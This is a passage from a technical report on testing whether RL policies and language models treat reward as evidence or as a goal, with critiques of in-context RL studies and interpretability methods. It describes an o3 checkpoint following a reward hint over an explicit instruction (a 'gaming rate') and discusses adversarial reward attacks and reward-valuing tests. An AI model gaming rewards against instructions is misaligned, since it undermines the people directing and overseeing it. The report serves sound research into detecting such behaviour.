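The policy, DPT, clearly uses its reward input. The learned attack hurt DPT much less than it hurt Thompson sampling. But in a variant where the levers' payouts followed a shared formula, an attack hurt DPT more than it hurt LinUCB, a standard algorithm, raising DPT's regret from 3.4 to 71.4 and LinUCB's from 3.5 to 35.9. The retrained network had learned to cope with that sort of attacker, but random offsets hurt it as much as before, so it had not learned to rely less on rewards in general.

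All these scores count only the true reward. A regret of 59.4 could come from a policy that had switched to the lever with the highest average displayed reward, which is the behavior Hubinger's proposal is meant to detect, or from one that was making worse choices in general.

Another of their tasks, a version of Dark Room, allows a partial answer. It has a 5 × 5 grid and two hidden goals, which give rewards of 1 and 2 for each step the agent stands on them. The attacker could add or subtract 1, again on 40% of steps. DPT's true reward over 200 steps fell from 306.8 to 143.5 under an attack trained against it. Yet the displayed reward must still have averaged at least 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 per step on the better goal, compared with at most 1.4 on the other goal and 0.4 on an empty square. A policy that was good at maximising the displayed reward would still have gone to the better goal, so the fall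 looks like a failure of inference. In training, a reward of 1 always meant that the agent was standing on a goal, so a single false 1 on an empty square could plausibly have led the network to treat that square as a goal.

### Reward as evidence or as goal

Doing well on the altered reward also wouldn't show that the policy values reward for its own sake. The policy may use the reward as evidence about the task, as a driver uses a fuel gauge. A false reading changes what the driver does, even though the driver doesn't care about the needle itself.

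DPT is a good example because it learned by supervised prediction, which never favored a high reward input as such. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the retrained version approximates Bayesian inference corrected for the attacker's interference, as one would correct for a faulty instrument. On an ordinary two-lever machine, this kind of policy is indistinguishable from one that acts to make the displayed number large. Both try the levers and settle on the one that appears to give more reward, so both settle on the wrong one when the rewards are flipped.

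A reward can give a policy more information than whether it succeeded. Byrd and colleagues' policies received no observation, so they had to infer their position from how the reward changed as they moved. They reached 95% of the performance of a policy with full information in steering a point to a target, 66% in pole balancing and 70% in a car-racing game. In the racing game, the car occasionally left the middle of the track. Byrd and colleagues interpret this as a way of getting more information from the reward before correcting course, but it could also be imperfect steering. With a fixed length of history, performance in the point task fell from 99% of the optimum in one dimension to 57% in six.

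Using reward as evidence can mean switching after a rewarded choice instead of repeating it, as an experiment with mice shows. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained 18 mice to choose left or right. Each choice led to an upper or a lower port, where the mice might get a reward. A choice led to its usual port on 80% of trials and to the other port on the rest. When one port gave rewards often, the other gave them rarely, and the two swapped from time to time. After a reward at the usual port, the mice tended to repeat their choice. After a reward at the unusual port, they tended to switch, which makes sense because the other choice was more likely to lead back to that port.

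Blanco-Pozo and colleagues could not tell from behaviour alone whether the mice learned a separate value for each port or inferred a single hidden state that governed both. Recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical through which reward is often thought to strengthen actions, supported the hidden state, since a reward at one port reduced the dopamine response to reaching the other port on the next trial. Stimulating or suppressing dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived had no effect on later choices. Rewards therefore seem to have changed choices by giving the mice information about the ports. Missing rewards had a weaker and less specific effect than rewards did, which is a reason to test a network separately with false rewards of 0 and of 1.

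A similar test for a network would use the reward from one lever as evidence about which other lever is good. Suppose each training episode starts with a forced pull of a third lever, which gives a reward of 0.2 when the left lever is good and 0.1 when the right one is. The good lever gives 1, so a trained policy should never return to the third lever. If changing the first reward from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the policy switch from right to left, the policy is using that reward as evidence, and both values are familiar from training. The experimenter could then display a reward of 1 after the forced pull. If the policy still switches to another lever, it isn't simply choosing the lever with the largest displayed reward. If it pulls the third lever again, the result is harder to interpret, because the policy may have learned that a reward of 1 indicates a good lever, whichever lever gave it.

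According to a formal criterion given by Everitt and colleagues, if a signal can affect what an agent values only through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the signal is to make it more informative. An ideal agent that used its reward input as evidence would therefore want the input to be accurate, whereas one that valued the input itself would want it to be high. An experimenter could test for this difference by adding a button that fixes the display at 1 and gives no payout. But a network has to encounter the button in training to learn what it does, and training will discourage pressing it if the training reward is the true payout and encourage pressing it if the training reward is the displayed number. The result may therefore mostly reflect which number the learning algorithm used.

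### Separating a reaction from relearning

Hubinger asks whether the agent switches to optimising the new reward, which can't be determined from its next action alone. A network that changes levers after every reward of 0 reacts to a false reward immediately without learning anything. Another network might hardly react to one false reward but change its behaviour completely after twenty.

Gradual change of this kind, with fixed weights, is in-context reinforcement learning. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a second learning algorithm, which arises from training by reward and runs in the network's changing activity. In the model described in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, the network receives each outcome for only one time step, so the outcome can affect later choices within a session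 only through the activity it leaves behind.

To separate the two effects, an experimenter could start three copies of the policy from the same saved hidden state after pull k. One copy gets the true rewards. Another gets one false reward and true rewards after that, and the last gets false rewards from then on. All three replay the same recorded actions and observations. For each later pull j, the experimenter records

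Dⱼ = π(aⱼ | false rewards) − π(aⱼ | true rewards),

where aⱼ is the action in the recording.

On the machine without a lamp, the good lever pays on 80% of pulls and the bad one on 20%. Suppose the policy has pulled the good lever ten times and been paid nine times. If the policy is a network that repeats its choice after a payout and switches otherwise, it switches immediately after a false reward of 0. The effect is gone on the next pull. If the false rewards continue, the network reacts as strongly to the twentieth as to the first.

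An ideal Bayesian policy starts with nine payouts and one failure, a lead of eight, so its belief in the lever is about 0.99998. Replacing the next payout with a false 0 leaves it with a lead of seven instead of nine and a belief of 0.99994, so its choice stays the same. If the experimenter flips every reward from then on, the lead shrinks by 0.6 per pull on average, and the policy stops choosing the lever after about thirteen pulls. When the true rewards return, it takes time to switch back. An experimenter who looked only at the next action would wrongly conclude that this policy ignores its reward input.

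Dⱼ has to be computed for individual episodes as well as for the average. A Bayesian policy that always takes the more likely lever changes its choice abruptly, but at a different pull in each episode, so the average over many episodes is a smooth curve. The log-odds of the action show the gradual part more directly, provided that the network's probabilities reflect the strength of its evidence.

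A rollout with the same false rewards can then show whether the policy has relearned. If it has, it should settle on the lever with the higher average displayed reward, and do so again when the experimenter changes which lever that is. A network that only reacts to each reward will keep changing levers whenever the displayed reward is 0, however long the episode lasts.

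## Changing the rewards in a language model's prompt

When a language model receives rewards in its prompt, they are text, so an experimenter can flip, scramble or delete them without access to the weights and without changing the recorded attempts. But whether the model has learned to use such numbers is less clear than for *RL²* or DPT, which were trained on many tasks where doing well required using past rewards. A general-purpose language model has probably had much less training of that kind.

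### The same loop with different rewards

Kwon and colleagues, whose paper also circulates as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*, studied what they call *direct* in-context reinforcement learning, a plain loop of attempts and numerical rewards in which past attempts are copied into the prompt word for word. Two of their three benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, require short Python programs, and the reward is the fraction of automatic tests passed. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text game about simple science experiments, which the model plays with commands like "move to kitchen". Its reward is the total score for the episode.

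In the first experiment the memory started empty and grew with each attempt. The model was Qwen-3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and it had 40 tasks from each benchmark. It made 50 attempts at each programming task, with up to ten earlier attempts in the prompt, and played ten episodes of each ScienceWorld task. The reward field took one of four forms:

- the true reward;
- the flipped reward, r_max − R + r_min, so that a pass rate of 0.8 appeared as 0.2;
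- a random reward, drawn from those that had occurred;
- no reward at all.

As a baseline, the model also attempted the tasks without any memory.

With true rewards, the model did clearly better than the baseline on all three benchmarks. It also beat the baseline with flipped rewards, scoring closer to the true-reward results than to the baseline, though slightly below the true-reward results on the programming tasks. Random and missing rewards made no detectable difference. The table gives the differences in final score with 95% confidence intervals. Programming scores run from 0 to 1, and the final ScienceWorld scores covered a range of about 80 points.

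| Benchmark | True minus random rewards | True minus no rewards |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | +0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | +0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| HumanEval+ | +0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | +0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | +1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |

All six intervals include zero, but some also include benefits large enough to matter to a programmer. On HumanEval+, true rewards could raise the pass rate by up to 13 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues did not report the same test for true against flipped rewards, which would be the most sensitive of the three comparisons.

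These tasks resemble the machine with a working lamp. The problem statement and the program together determine which tests the program passes, so a model that can judge a program learns little from its pass rate. In ScienceWorld, the game's replies reveal much of what the score measures. The results without rewards are therefore fairly good evidence that this model doesn't need the reward in these tasks, but they can't show whether it uses the reward. Flipping the rewards can show this, and doing so seems to have lowered the programming scores a little.

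### Holding the memory fixed

The first experiment was a rollout, so after a few rounds its conditions differed in their attempts as well as their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that varied only the reward field. The model made five attempts at each problem without any memory, and the same five went into the prompt in every condition. The experiment covered six models and 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs.

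They sorted the pairs by average score. A pair was *reward-sensitive* if true rewards beat the baseline, random rewards and flipped rewards. It was *reward-agnostic* if true rewards beat the baseline but at least one kind of false reward did as well or better. The rest showed no improvement.

| Models | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B | 141 | 33 | 6 |
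| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72 | 100 | 8 |
| All six | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Kwon and colleagues classify 14 of 360 pairs (3.9%) as reward-sensitive and conclude that reward content has little direct influence. But the 213 pairs without improvement could not have counted as reward-sensitive, even if false rewards made the model much worse. Without those pairs, the share is 14 of 147, or 9.5%.

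That is still suspiciously low. If a model ignored the rewards completely, its three scores would differ only by chance. Without ties, the score with true rewards would then be the highest in a third of all pairs, and somewhat more often among pairs where it also beats the baseline. So at least 49 of the 147 pairs should have looked reward-sensitive by chance. Only 14 did, probably because ties were common and the sorting rule counts every tie for first place as reward-agnostic. Ties happen easily on short programming problems, because a model may pass every test whether the rewards are true or false.

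In many of the prompts, all five attempts may also have earned the same reward, so the true rewards would not have distinguished one attempt from another. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all five attempts right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Identical rewards are also common on problems that it nearly always fails completely. A more informative analysis would use only the problems where the five attempts earned different rewards, and report the average gap between true and flipped rewards instead of counting wins.

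The same sorting rule gave a different result when the memory grew. Half of the MBPP+ tasks that improved were then reward-sensitive. The effect of reward might build up over 50 attempts, but the counts don't settle whether it does, because growing memories also make exact ties less likely and a half is not far above the third expected by chance.

### Which attempts the model repeats

The third experiment measured the use of reward more directly. If the reward influences the model, it should be more likely to repeat an attempt that has a high reward attached than one with a low reward. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a programming problem in the prompt of Qwen-3.5-9B and tracked the best and worst of them. For a tracked attempt τ in a memory M, they computed

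Δ = log π(τ | M) − log π(τ | M without τ),

averaged over the tokens of τ. This is how much likelier the exact text becomes when the prompt contains it.

| Rewards in the prompt | Δ for the worst attempt | Δ for the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| all true | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| true, except that the tracked attempt's is flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 |
| all flipped | 0.494 | 0.151 |

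True rewards made the worst attempt less likely and the best one more likely, and flipping the tracked attempt's reward reversed both shifts. The model therefore uses the reward, and in the desired direction. Kwon and colleagues compare the largest change from the condition without rewards, 0.058, with the change from showing the worst attempt at all, 0.416. The effect of the reward is about 14% of the effect of the attempt.

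That figure is probably too low. The row with all rewards flipped, which appears only in the appendix, already exceeds it, with a change of 0.078. The choice of baseline matters too. Adding rewards to a prompt that had none also changes the second term of Δ, because the other nine attempts acquire rewards as well. Flipping only the tracked attempt's reward leaves the second term alone, since that attempt is missing from it. The difference between the second and third rows is then

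log π(τ | τ has a false reward) − log π(τ | τ has its true reward),

which is the effect of a counterfactual reward. It comes to 0.114 for the worst attempt, or 27% of the effect of showing it, and to 0.028 for the best, or 17%. Showing the attempt still matters several times more than its reward does.

(These are averages per token, so they add up over a whole program. A difference of 0.114 per token makes the exact text of a 100-token program about 90,000 times more likely, though a program that long may have had a negligible probability to begin with.)

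#### Repetition in the model's own output

Kwon and colleagues also had the model write 500 programs per condition and counted how often one matched a tracked attempt, ignoring differences like spacing. With no attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of the programs matched one of the ten attempts. With the attempts but no rewards, 34.3% did, and with the attempts and their true rewards, 30.5% did. The table gives the percentages for the two tracked attempts.

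| Prompt | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| problem only | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| attempts, no rewards | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| attempts, true rewards | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| tracked attempt's reward flipped | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| all rewards set to 0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| true rewards, tracked attempt placed last | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| true rewards, five extra copies of the tracked attempt | 3.5 | 22.8 |
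| true rewards, model writes a short thought first | 1.3 | 5.7 |

Showing the best attempt without a reward raised its rate by 0.7 points, and adding its true reward raised the rate by another 1.2 points. For this attempt, the reward therefore made at least as much difference as the attempt itself.

Differences this small are unreliable, though. Setting only the worst attempt's reward to 0 left Δ unchanged to four decimal places, presumably because that reward was nearly always 0 already and the prompts were the same, yet the repetition rate was 2.2% instead of 2.5%. The appendix also gives different rates for the flipped reward (3.6% and 2.4%) and for placing the best attempt last (14.9%). The effects go in the same direction in both versions, but the log-probabilities are better evidence than the counts.

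Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much bigger effect, raising how often the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as evidence that position matters more than reward. But moving the *worst* attempt to the end raised its rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%, whereas a model that just copied the last attempt in its prompt would have repeated both. Adding extra copies of an attempt also had a much larger effect for the best attempt than for the worst. (The appendix's text attributes the large effects to the worst attempt, but both tables show them for the best.)

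This contrast may arise because the model copies the last attempt if its reward is high, just as the "both" network on the lamp machine needs two signals. In that case, the reward would partly explain the jump to 13.2%. Alternatively, the model may recognize from the program itself that it is good. Placing the best attempt last with its reward flipped would distinguish the two explanations, but Kwon and colleagues don't report that condition. The last row is similarly ambiguous. Writing a thought first widened the gap between the two attempts from 0.5 points to 4.4, but the model could have been thinking about either the rewards or the programs.

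In a further condition, the prompt included a plain-English instruction not to imitate the repeated failures and to try a meaningfully different direction. Qwen-3.5-9B still repeated attempts from the prompt at the same rate, about 30%. A model that doesn't follow a direct instruction to try something different is a weak subject for testing whether language models in general respond to a low reward. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no models above 100 billion parameters and none trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. Conclusions from their results shouldn't extend to either group.

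#### What the attempts contribute

If the reward does little, something else in the prompt must explain the improvement. Kwon and colleagues compare their results with those of Min and colleagues (2022), who studied ordinary in-context learning, where the prompt contains worked examples. Min and colleagues found that examples with random labels helped language models nearly as much as correctly labeled ones, so the form of the examples seemed to matter more than whether their labels were correct.

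They tested this for past attempts by corrupting them. On MBPP, the average score was 0.245 with the model's own earlier attempts in the prompt, 0.243 when they shuffled the middle lines of each program, 0.251 when they spliced programs together line by line, and 0.242 when they inserted a random token that broke the syntax. Attempts at a different problem lowered the score to 0.122. They conclude that the attempts must be real attempts at the same task but needn't be correct.

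The ScienceWorld results fit less well. Shuffling again did no harm, but attempts at a different task gave a score of −43.0, almost the same as the −42.2 from the model's own history on the right task. Scores can be negative because a fatal mistake loses around 100 points. Random valid actions gave −68.2. So in ScienceWorld the attempts had to be sensible play, but it isn't clear that they had to be at the same task.

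Software can also use the reward to choose which past attempts go in the prompt. When Kwon and colleagues filled the prompt with the highest-scoring attempts from memory, the model did better than with the lowest-scoring ones. An agent built this way depends on reward even if the number never appears in the prompt, so removing only the reward text would miss that dependence.

### An earlier paper with the opposite result

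*Reward Is Enough*, by Kefan Song, Amir Moeini and colleagues, argues that language models do carry out reinforcement learning in their prompts. Its method is the same loop of attempts and rewards, with an added instruction. On alternate rounds, the instruction tells the model to produce something completely different from its earlier attempts, or to use them to earn a higher reward. Song and colleagues used three main tasks:

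- in the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and GPT-4.1 both plays and rates each step from 0 to 3;
- in creative writing, the model writes four paragraphs with prescribed last sentences, and GPT-4.1 rates their coherence from 1 to 10;
- in ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini plays and the game supplies the rewards.

After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of 100 Game of 24 problems, compared with 49% for keeping the best of its independent attempts. In ScienceWorld, its average best score was 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for independent attempts.

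Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, because the independent attempts also lacked the memory. The relevant evidence comes from two ablations, one that set every reward to 0 and another that removed the rewards and always told the model to produce something different. Song and colleagues plot the results without listing the numbers. They report that performance dropped when the reward was absent, and describe the second ablation as significantly worse than the full method.

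#### Tasks and metric

Both papers use ScienceWorld, so a difference in tasks can't fully explain the disagreement, but their prompts present rewards differently. *Reward Is Enough* attaches rewards to individual actions. In one example, the prompt records a reward of 66 next to the model's command to focus on some water. Kwon and colleagues give one total per episode, so the prompt doesn't show which commands earned the points. A reward next to the action that produced it carries more information, so removing it might well hurt performance more.

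The two studies also use different metrics. Song and colleagues base their discussion of the ablations on the *running maximum*, the best score on each problem so far, while Kwon and colleagues use the score of the current attempt. The running maximum favours models that vary their answers. Suppose one model has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, while another always repeats its first answer and is right on 10% of problems. Both average 10% per attempt, but after 50 attempts the first has solved 99.5% of the problems and the second still only 10%.

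If zero rewards made GPT-4.1 repeat itself more, they would lower the running maximum without making its typical attempt worse. But more repetition can't easily explain the result of the other ablation, in which the model was instructed to give a different response every time. That instruction should have increased variety and so favoured the condition without rewards.

#### What a reward of zero means

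Setting all rewards to 0 gives the model false information in each of these tasks. In one of the paper's Game of 24 examples, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model begins with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and the step gets a 3, the top rating. This rating is correct because 6 × (13 − 9) = 24. With all rewards set to 0, the same step would get the rating that the evaluator uses for "impossible". The player's prompt doesn't explain the scale, but it includes an instruction to look for higher rewards, so a 0 still marks the step as one to avoid. In creative writing, 0 is below the bottom of the scale, and in ScienceWorld the command that earned 66 points would appear to have earned nothing.

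A drop in performance under these conditions suggests that the model uses the number, but doesn't show that true rewards are better than none. Kwon and colleagues made that second comparison and found a difference near zero. They also tried all-zero rewards, but measured repetition instead of the score. Qwen-3.5-9B repeated the best attempt 1.7% of the time with all-zero rewards and 1.8% with no rewards, so at least for that attempt it treated zeros much like missing rewards.

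The ablation without rewards doesn't provide the missing comparison either, because it also changes the instruction. The full method's prompt includes an instruction to give the best possible answer every other round, but the ablation's prompt never does. A model that must keep producing something different can't return to a nearly correct solution and fix it, whether or not its prompt includes rewards. A fair test would use an instruction such as "improve on your best attempt so far" in both conditions and remove only the reward values from one.

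The most likely explanation for the disagreement is therefore that the two papers made different edits. Replacing the rewards with zeros gave the model false rewards, while the prompts without rewards also had different instructions. But the models also differed, and GPT-4.1 may benefit more from true rewards than Qwen-3.5-9B does. Running the four reward conditions from Kwon and colleagues on GPT-4.1, with the prompts and tasks of *Reward Is Enough*, would test this.

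#### A task without a lamp

The best evidence for reward use in *Reward Is Enough* comes from another experiment. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended, and had it reproduce each abstract. Its reward was ROUGE recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. The score rose to 0.59 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.46 for Reflexion, a method in which the model writes advice to itself between attempts.

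In this task the model doesn't know the real abstract, so it can't judge its attempts by rereading them. Apart from the title and the model's general knowledge, the reward is its only clue. Of the tasks in the two papers, this one is closest to the machine without a lamp, and improvement on it is much harder to explain by imitation.

The score could still have risen without the model using the reward. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so a longer abstract tends to score higher, and the model's abstracts may have grown longer each round simply because it elaborated on what was already in the prompt. A limit on length would rule this out. A run with random rewards would also test it, but Song and colleagues don't report one. If the score still climbed to 0.59 in such a run, the model would not be learning from the rewards.

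### A reward received and a reward described

All the rewards so far in this section came after an attempt and recorded how well it went. A prompt can also state in advance what will earn a reward. On the two-lever machine, this would be a sign that reads "the left lever pays" rather than a payout. The sign identifies the good lever before the first pull, and its wording doesn't depend on anything the policy does.

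In this report, the sign is part of the observation, not a reward input. A model could respond strongly to the sign and hardly at all to the payouts, or the reverse, because using the sign takes reading comprehension and some trust in whoever wrote it, while using the payouts takes comparing past attempts. Evidence that a language model acts on stated incentives therefore doesn't contradict the weak effects that Kwon and colleagues found.

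*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, tests rewards that are described in the prompt. It appeared shortly after *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). The post examines three checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. One comes from early and one from late in a stretch of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The third is the released version.

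The prompt contains a direct instruction and a field with a conflicting hint about the reward. An odd number follows the hint instead of the instruction. The post calls the share of odd answers the *gaming rate*, and finds that it rose as this training went on.

#### Relabelling the field

A model could have a high gaming rate without aiming for a high reward, or even understanding the hint. The hint is so conspicuous in such a short prompt that its presence alone might lead the model to produce an odd number. To check, the researchers kept the hint and changed the name of the field. The model followed the hint increasingly often over the course of training when the field was called "score" or "grade", but didn't follow it when the name was negative, such as "cost" or "loss".

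Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers:

| The model | Field named "reward" | Field named "cost" |
|---|---|---|
| acts on what the field means | odd | not odd |
| reacts to a conspicuous hint | odd | odd |
| obeys the instruction | not odd | not odd |

Only the first row fits the results for the late checkpoint, at least as a tendency. Relabelling changes the meaning of the word and anything else the model associates with it, but it controls for the hint's position, format and prominence, which stay the same. The model may have seen "score" and "grade" in many training tasks where a high value was good, and "cost" in few or none. The post also lists "evaluation" among the names that stopped the model from following the hint, and that word isn't negative in the way that "cost" is. So familiarity with particular words may explain part of the pattern.

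The "cost" column also can't show whether the model still uses the field under that name, because a model that minimises the cost and one that only follows the instruction give the same answer. An experimenter could fix this by attaching the cost to the number that the instruction asks for, so that the two models would give different answers.

#### Paraphrasing the instruction

The researchers also reworded the instructions. This changed the gaming rate considerably, but the late checkpoint had a higher rate than both the early checkpoint and the released o3 in every version. The rate from any single prompt therefore means little, while the ranking of the late checkpoint above the other two is more reliable. According to the post, the model goes through many readings of the prompt before it answers, and the rate reflects which reading it tends to favor. The rate doesn't show that the model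 believes the statement in the field.

#### Combining the two tests

In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards that the model had received with four verbal labels, from "failure" to "success". Flipping the numbers had made no clear difference to Qwen-3.5-9B's performance there, but flipping the words lowered it. The weak effect of reward in their main experiments may therefore be partly due to the model's trouble with bare numbers.

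A further experiment could change only the heading above the numbers, from "pass rate" to "failure rate", and leave every attempt and number as it is. This would reverse the meaning of the numbers without introducing unfamiliar values or moving the highest number to a different program. If the model takes the heading into account, it should avoid the attempt it was previously most inclined to repeat. If it favours large numbers whatever they measure, or good programs whatever their label, its preference should not change.

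## Tracing the reward inside the network

Giving a policy a false reward can show that its action depends on the reward input, but not how the reward affects the action inside the network. To find that out, researchers examine the network's internal activity. Their methods range from scores a program computes in seconds to experiments that edit one component at a time. The quick methods are the easiest to misread when two inputs carry the same information.

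### Attribution scores

The most basic attribution score is the gradient ∂f/∂r, the rate at which the output f changes when the reward input r changes slightly. The integrated gradients that Fang and Rajan used average this rate between a baseline x′ and the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + u(x − x′)) du.

On the lamp machine, let f be 1 for "repeat the lever" and 0 for "switch". The method needs formulas that also cover values between 0 and 1, so we can write the "either" network as r + o − ro and the "both" network as ro. The baseline is an unpaid pull with the lamp off, (0, 0), and the real input is a paid pull with the lamp on, (1, 1). Both inputs equal u all along the line between them, so the reward's scores are

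- "either": ∫₀¹ (1 − u) du = ½;
- "both": ∫₀¹ u du = ½.

The lamp gets the other half in each case. Shapley values give the same answer. In the "either" network, the input revealed first gets all the credit, and in the "both" network, the input revealed second gets it all, so each input averages ½ over the two orders.

The plain gradient does distinguish these two networks.

| Network | Integrated gradients or Shapley (reward, lamp) | Gradient for the reward at (0, 0) | Gradient for the reward at (1, 1) |
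|---|---|---|---|
| follows the reward: r | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| follows the lamp: o | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| either: r + o − ro | ½, ½ | 1 | 0 |
| both: ro | ½, ½ | 0 | 1 |
| averages them: (r + o)/2 | ½, ½ | ½ | ½ |

The general formula a + br + co + d·ro explains the pattern. The coefficient d is the interaction between the two signals, and the reward's integrated gradient is b + d/2. The method splits the interaction evenly between the inputs and doesn't report it separately. A score of ½ for the reward could therefore come from a network that would do just as well without the reward or one that would fail without it.

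The gradient can also understate the reward's influence, because trained networks tend to saturate. Suppose a "both" network repeats its lever with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = 20r + 20o − 30. At (1, 1) the probability is so close to 1 that the gradient is only about 0.001, yet setting the reward to 0 makes the network switch.

### Attention maps

Some policies use attention to select parts of their input, and a picture of the attention weights seems to show directly which parts mattered. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari-playing agent that uses attention this way. A vision network processes the screen, and a recurrent policy network sends it four queries at each step. Each query produces a map of weights over the image, and the policy network receives only the weighted averages, so areas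 with no weight contribute almost nothing.

The policy network also receives the previous reward and the previous action, which the diagram of the model omits for clarity. These inputs bypass the image attention, so attention maps over the screen cannot show whether, or how heavily, the agent uses its reward input. Mott and colleagues write that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

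The maps do show the agent attending to the score on the screen. The score overlaps with the reward in the same way as the lamp, since an increase in the score is usually the reward. The agent might be reading the reward from the pixels, from the separate input or from both. The reward can also influence where the agent looks, because the queries come from the policy network's memory, which has received earlier rewards. An experimenter could test this by changing one reward input and checking whether the next map changes.

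Mott and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the observation. They pasted an extra fish into the image in Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired, then turned back and fired again when the fish didn't disappear. The agent's response to this edit, rather than the attention map, is good evidence that the attended object caused the action.

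#### Attention to reward tokens

In a transformer, the reward has its own tokens and can appear in the map. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that when a decision transformer predicts an action, most of its attention goes to state tokens and little to return-to-go tokens, and concludes that the target return probably has little influence on the action. Such models often behave accordingly. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* requested returns at intervals of 100 from several existing models and averaged 30 episodes for each target. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the return the models achieved barely changed with the request.

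But a small weight doesn't always mean a small influence. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations in parallel, called *heads*. Take a head that attends to just two tokens, the return-to-go R and the current state. Its output is

z = c·v_R + (1 − c)·v_s,

where c is the share of attention on the return. The return affects v_R, but it also affects c, because the head compares its query with a key computed from the return. Suppose that with an obstacle ahead, the return's attention score is −5R and the state's is 0. At R = 0.9 the return gets about 1% of the attention, and at R = −1 it gets 99%. The map for R = 0.9 would show a head that ignores the return, although the value of the return is what sent the attention elsewhere.

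Heads can also have fixed attention patterns. *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* finds that some heads in decision transformers built from pretrained language models attend almost entirely to the latest input token. When the model predicts an action, that token is the current state, so the map shows heavy attention to the observation, but the pattern comes from the language model's earlier training on text.

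A head's attention can correlate with reward even if the head doesn't respond to the reward itself. *Reward Is Enough* analyzes Qwen3-32B on the creative writing task, where each earlier response in the prompt had a reward of 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29.1%), the average attention to a response correlated significantly with its reward, compared with 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to the high-reward responses and others more to the low-reward ones. If the rewards reflected the quality of the writing, a head could track them by responding to the text. Later responses may also have been better, and because attention often depends on position, this could produce a correlation too. Swapping the 1s and 10s while leaving every response in place would show how many of the 597 heads respond to the number.

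### Probes

A *probe* is a decoder like the ones that Fang and Rajan trained on their network's activity. If a probe can predict the last reward from the hidden state, the hidden state contains information about that reward, but the information may have come from the observation. For example, a lamp-following network that ignores its reward input still stores whether the lamp was on, and a probe trained on that memory will predict the reward correctly every time.

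To find out where the probe's information comes from, the experimenter can replay the same episodes with the reward input blanked and train a new probe to predict the payout the environment actually gave. A new probe is needed because the old one might fail just because blanking the reward shifted the network's activity. If the new probe does no better than chance, the information came from the reward input. If it still succeeds, the network can get the information from another source, but it may also get it from the reward input when that is available.

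To find out whether the reward input itself reaches a layer, the experimenter has to set the reward and the lamp independently and train a separate probe for each. In ordinary episodes the two signals always agree, so a probe trained on those episodes can use a trace of either one, just as the policy can use either signal.

Reward can be decodable even when the network has no reward input at all. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on a language model as it writes out solutions to problems. At the end of each paragraph, the researchers estimate the expected reward V by letting the model finish the solution several times. The probe's target is the change from one paragraph to the next,

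δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁),

where γ is a discount factor, and training uses only paragraphs where this change exceeds 0.3 in either direction. The paper calls the neurons that encode it "dopamine neurons". But the reward is only a label that the researchers computed for the probe. The model wrote its solution without receiving one, so what the probe detects must come from the problem and the text so far.

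A successful probe also does not show whether later layers use the reward information. The network may carry it forward only because training did not remove it.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests whether an internal component carries a difference in behaviour. The method needs two runs, a *source* and a *target*. To trace the reward, they should differ only in the reward:

1. Run the policy on a history in which the last pull paid, and save all its internal activations. This is the source.
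2. Change the last reward from 1 to 0, leave every observation, action and earlier reward alone, and run the policy again. This is the target.
3. Run the target once more, but replace one activation, such as the output of one head at one token, with the saved activation from the source. The network recomputes everything after that point.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the source.

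The measure is usually a difference m between the logits of two actions. A logit is the score that the network computes for an action before converting the scores to probabilities. The share restored is

(m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target).

A result of 1 means that patching the component alone restores the source's preference, and 0 means that patching it has no effect.

What patching can show depends on which runs are compared. If the source is a rewarded pull with the lamp on and the target is an unrewarded pull with the lamp off, patching could find where the network stores the fact that the pull was rewarded, but not whether that information came from the lamp or the reward. If the lamp stays on in both runs, the difference must come from the reward. The "either" network, however, repeats its lever in both of these runs, so the denominator is zero and there is no effect to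 trace. Tracing the reward in that network requires the lamp to be off in both runs, while the "both" network requires it to be on.

#### Backup pathways

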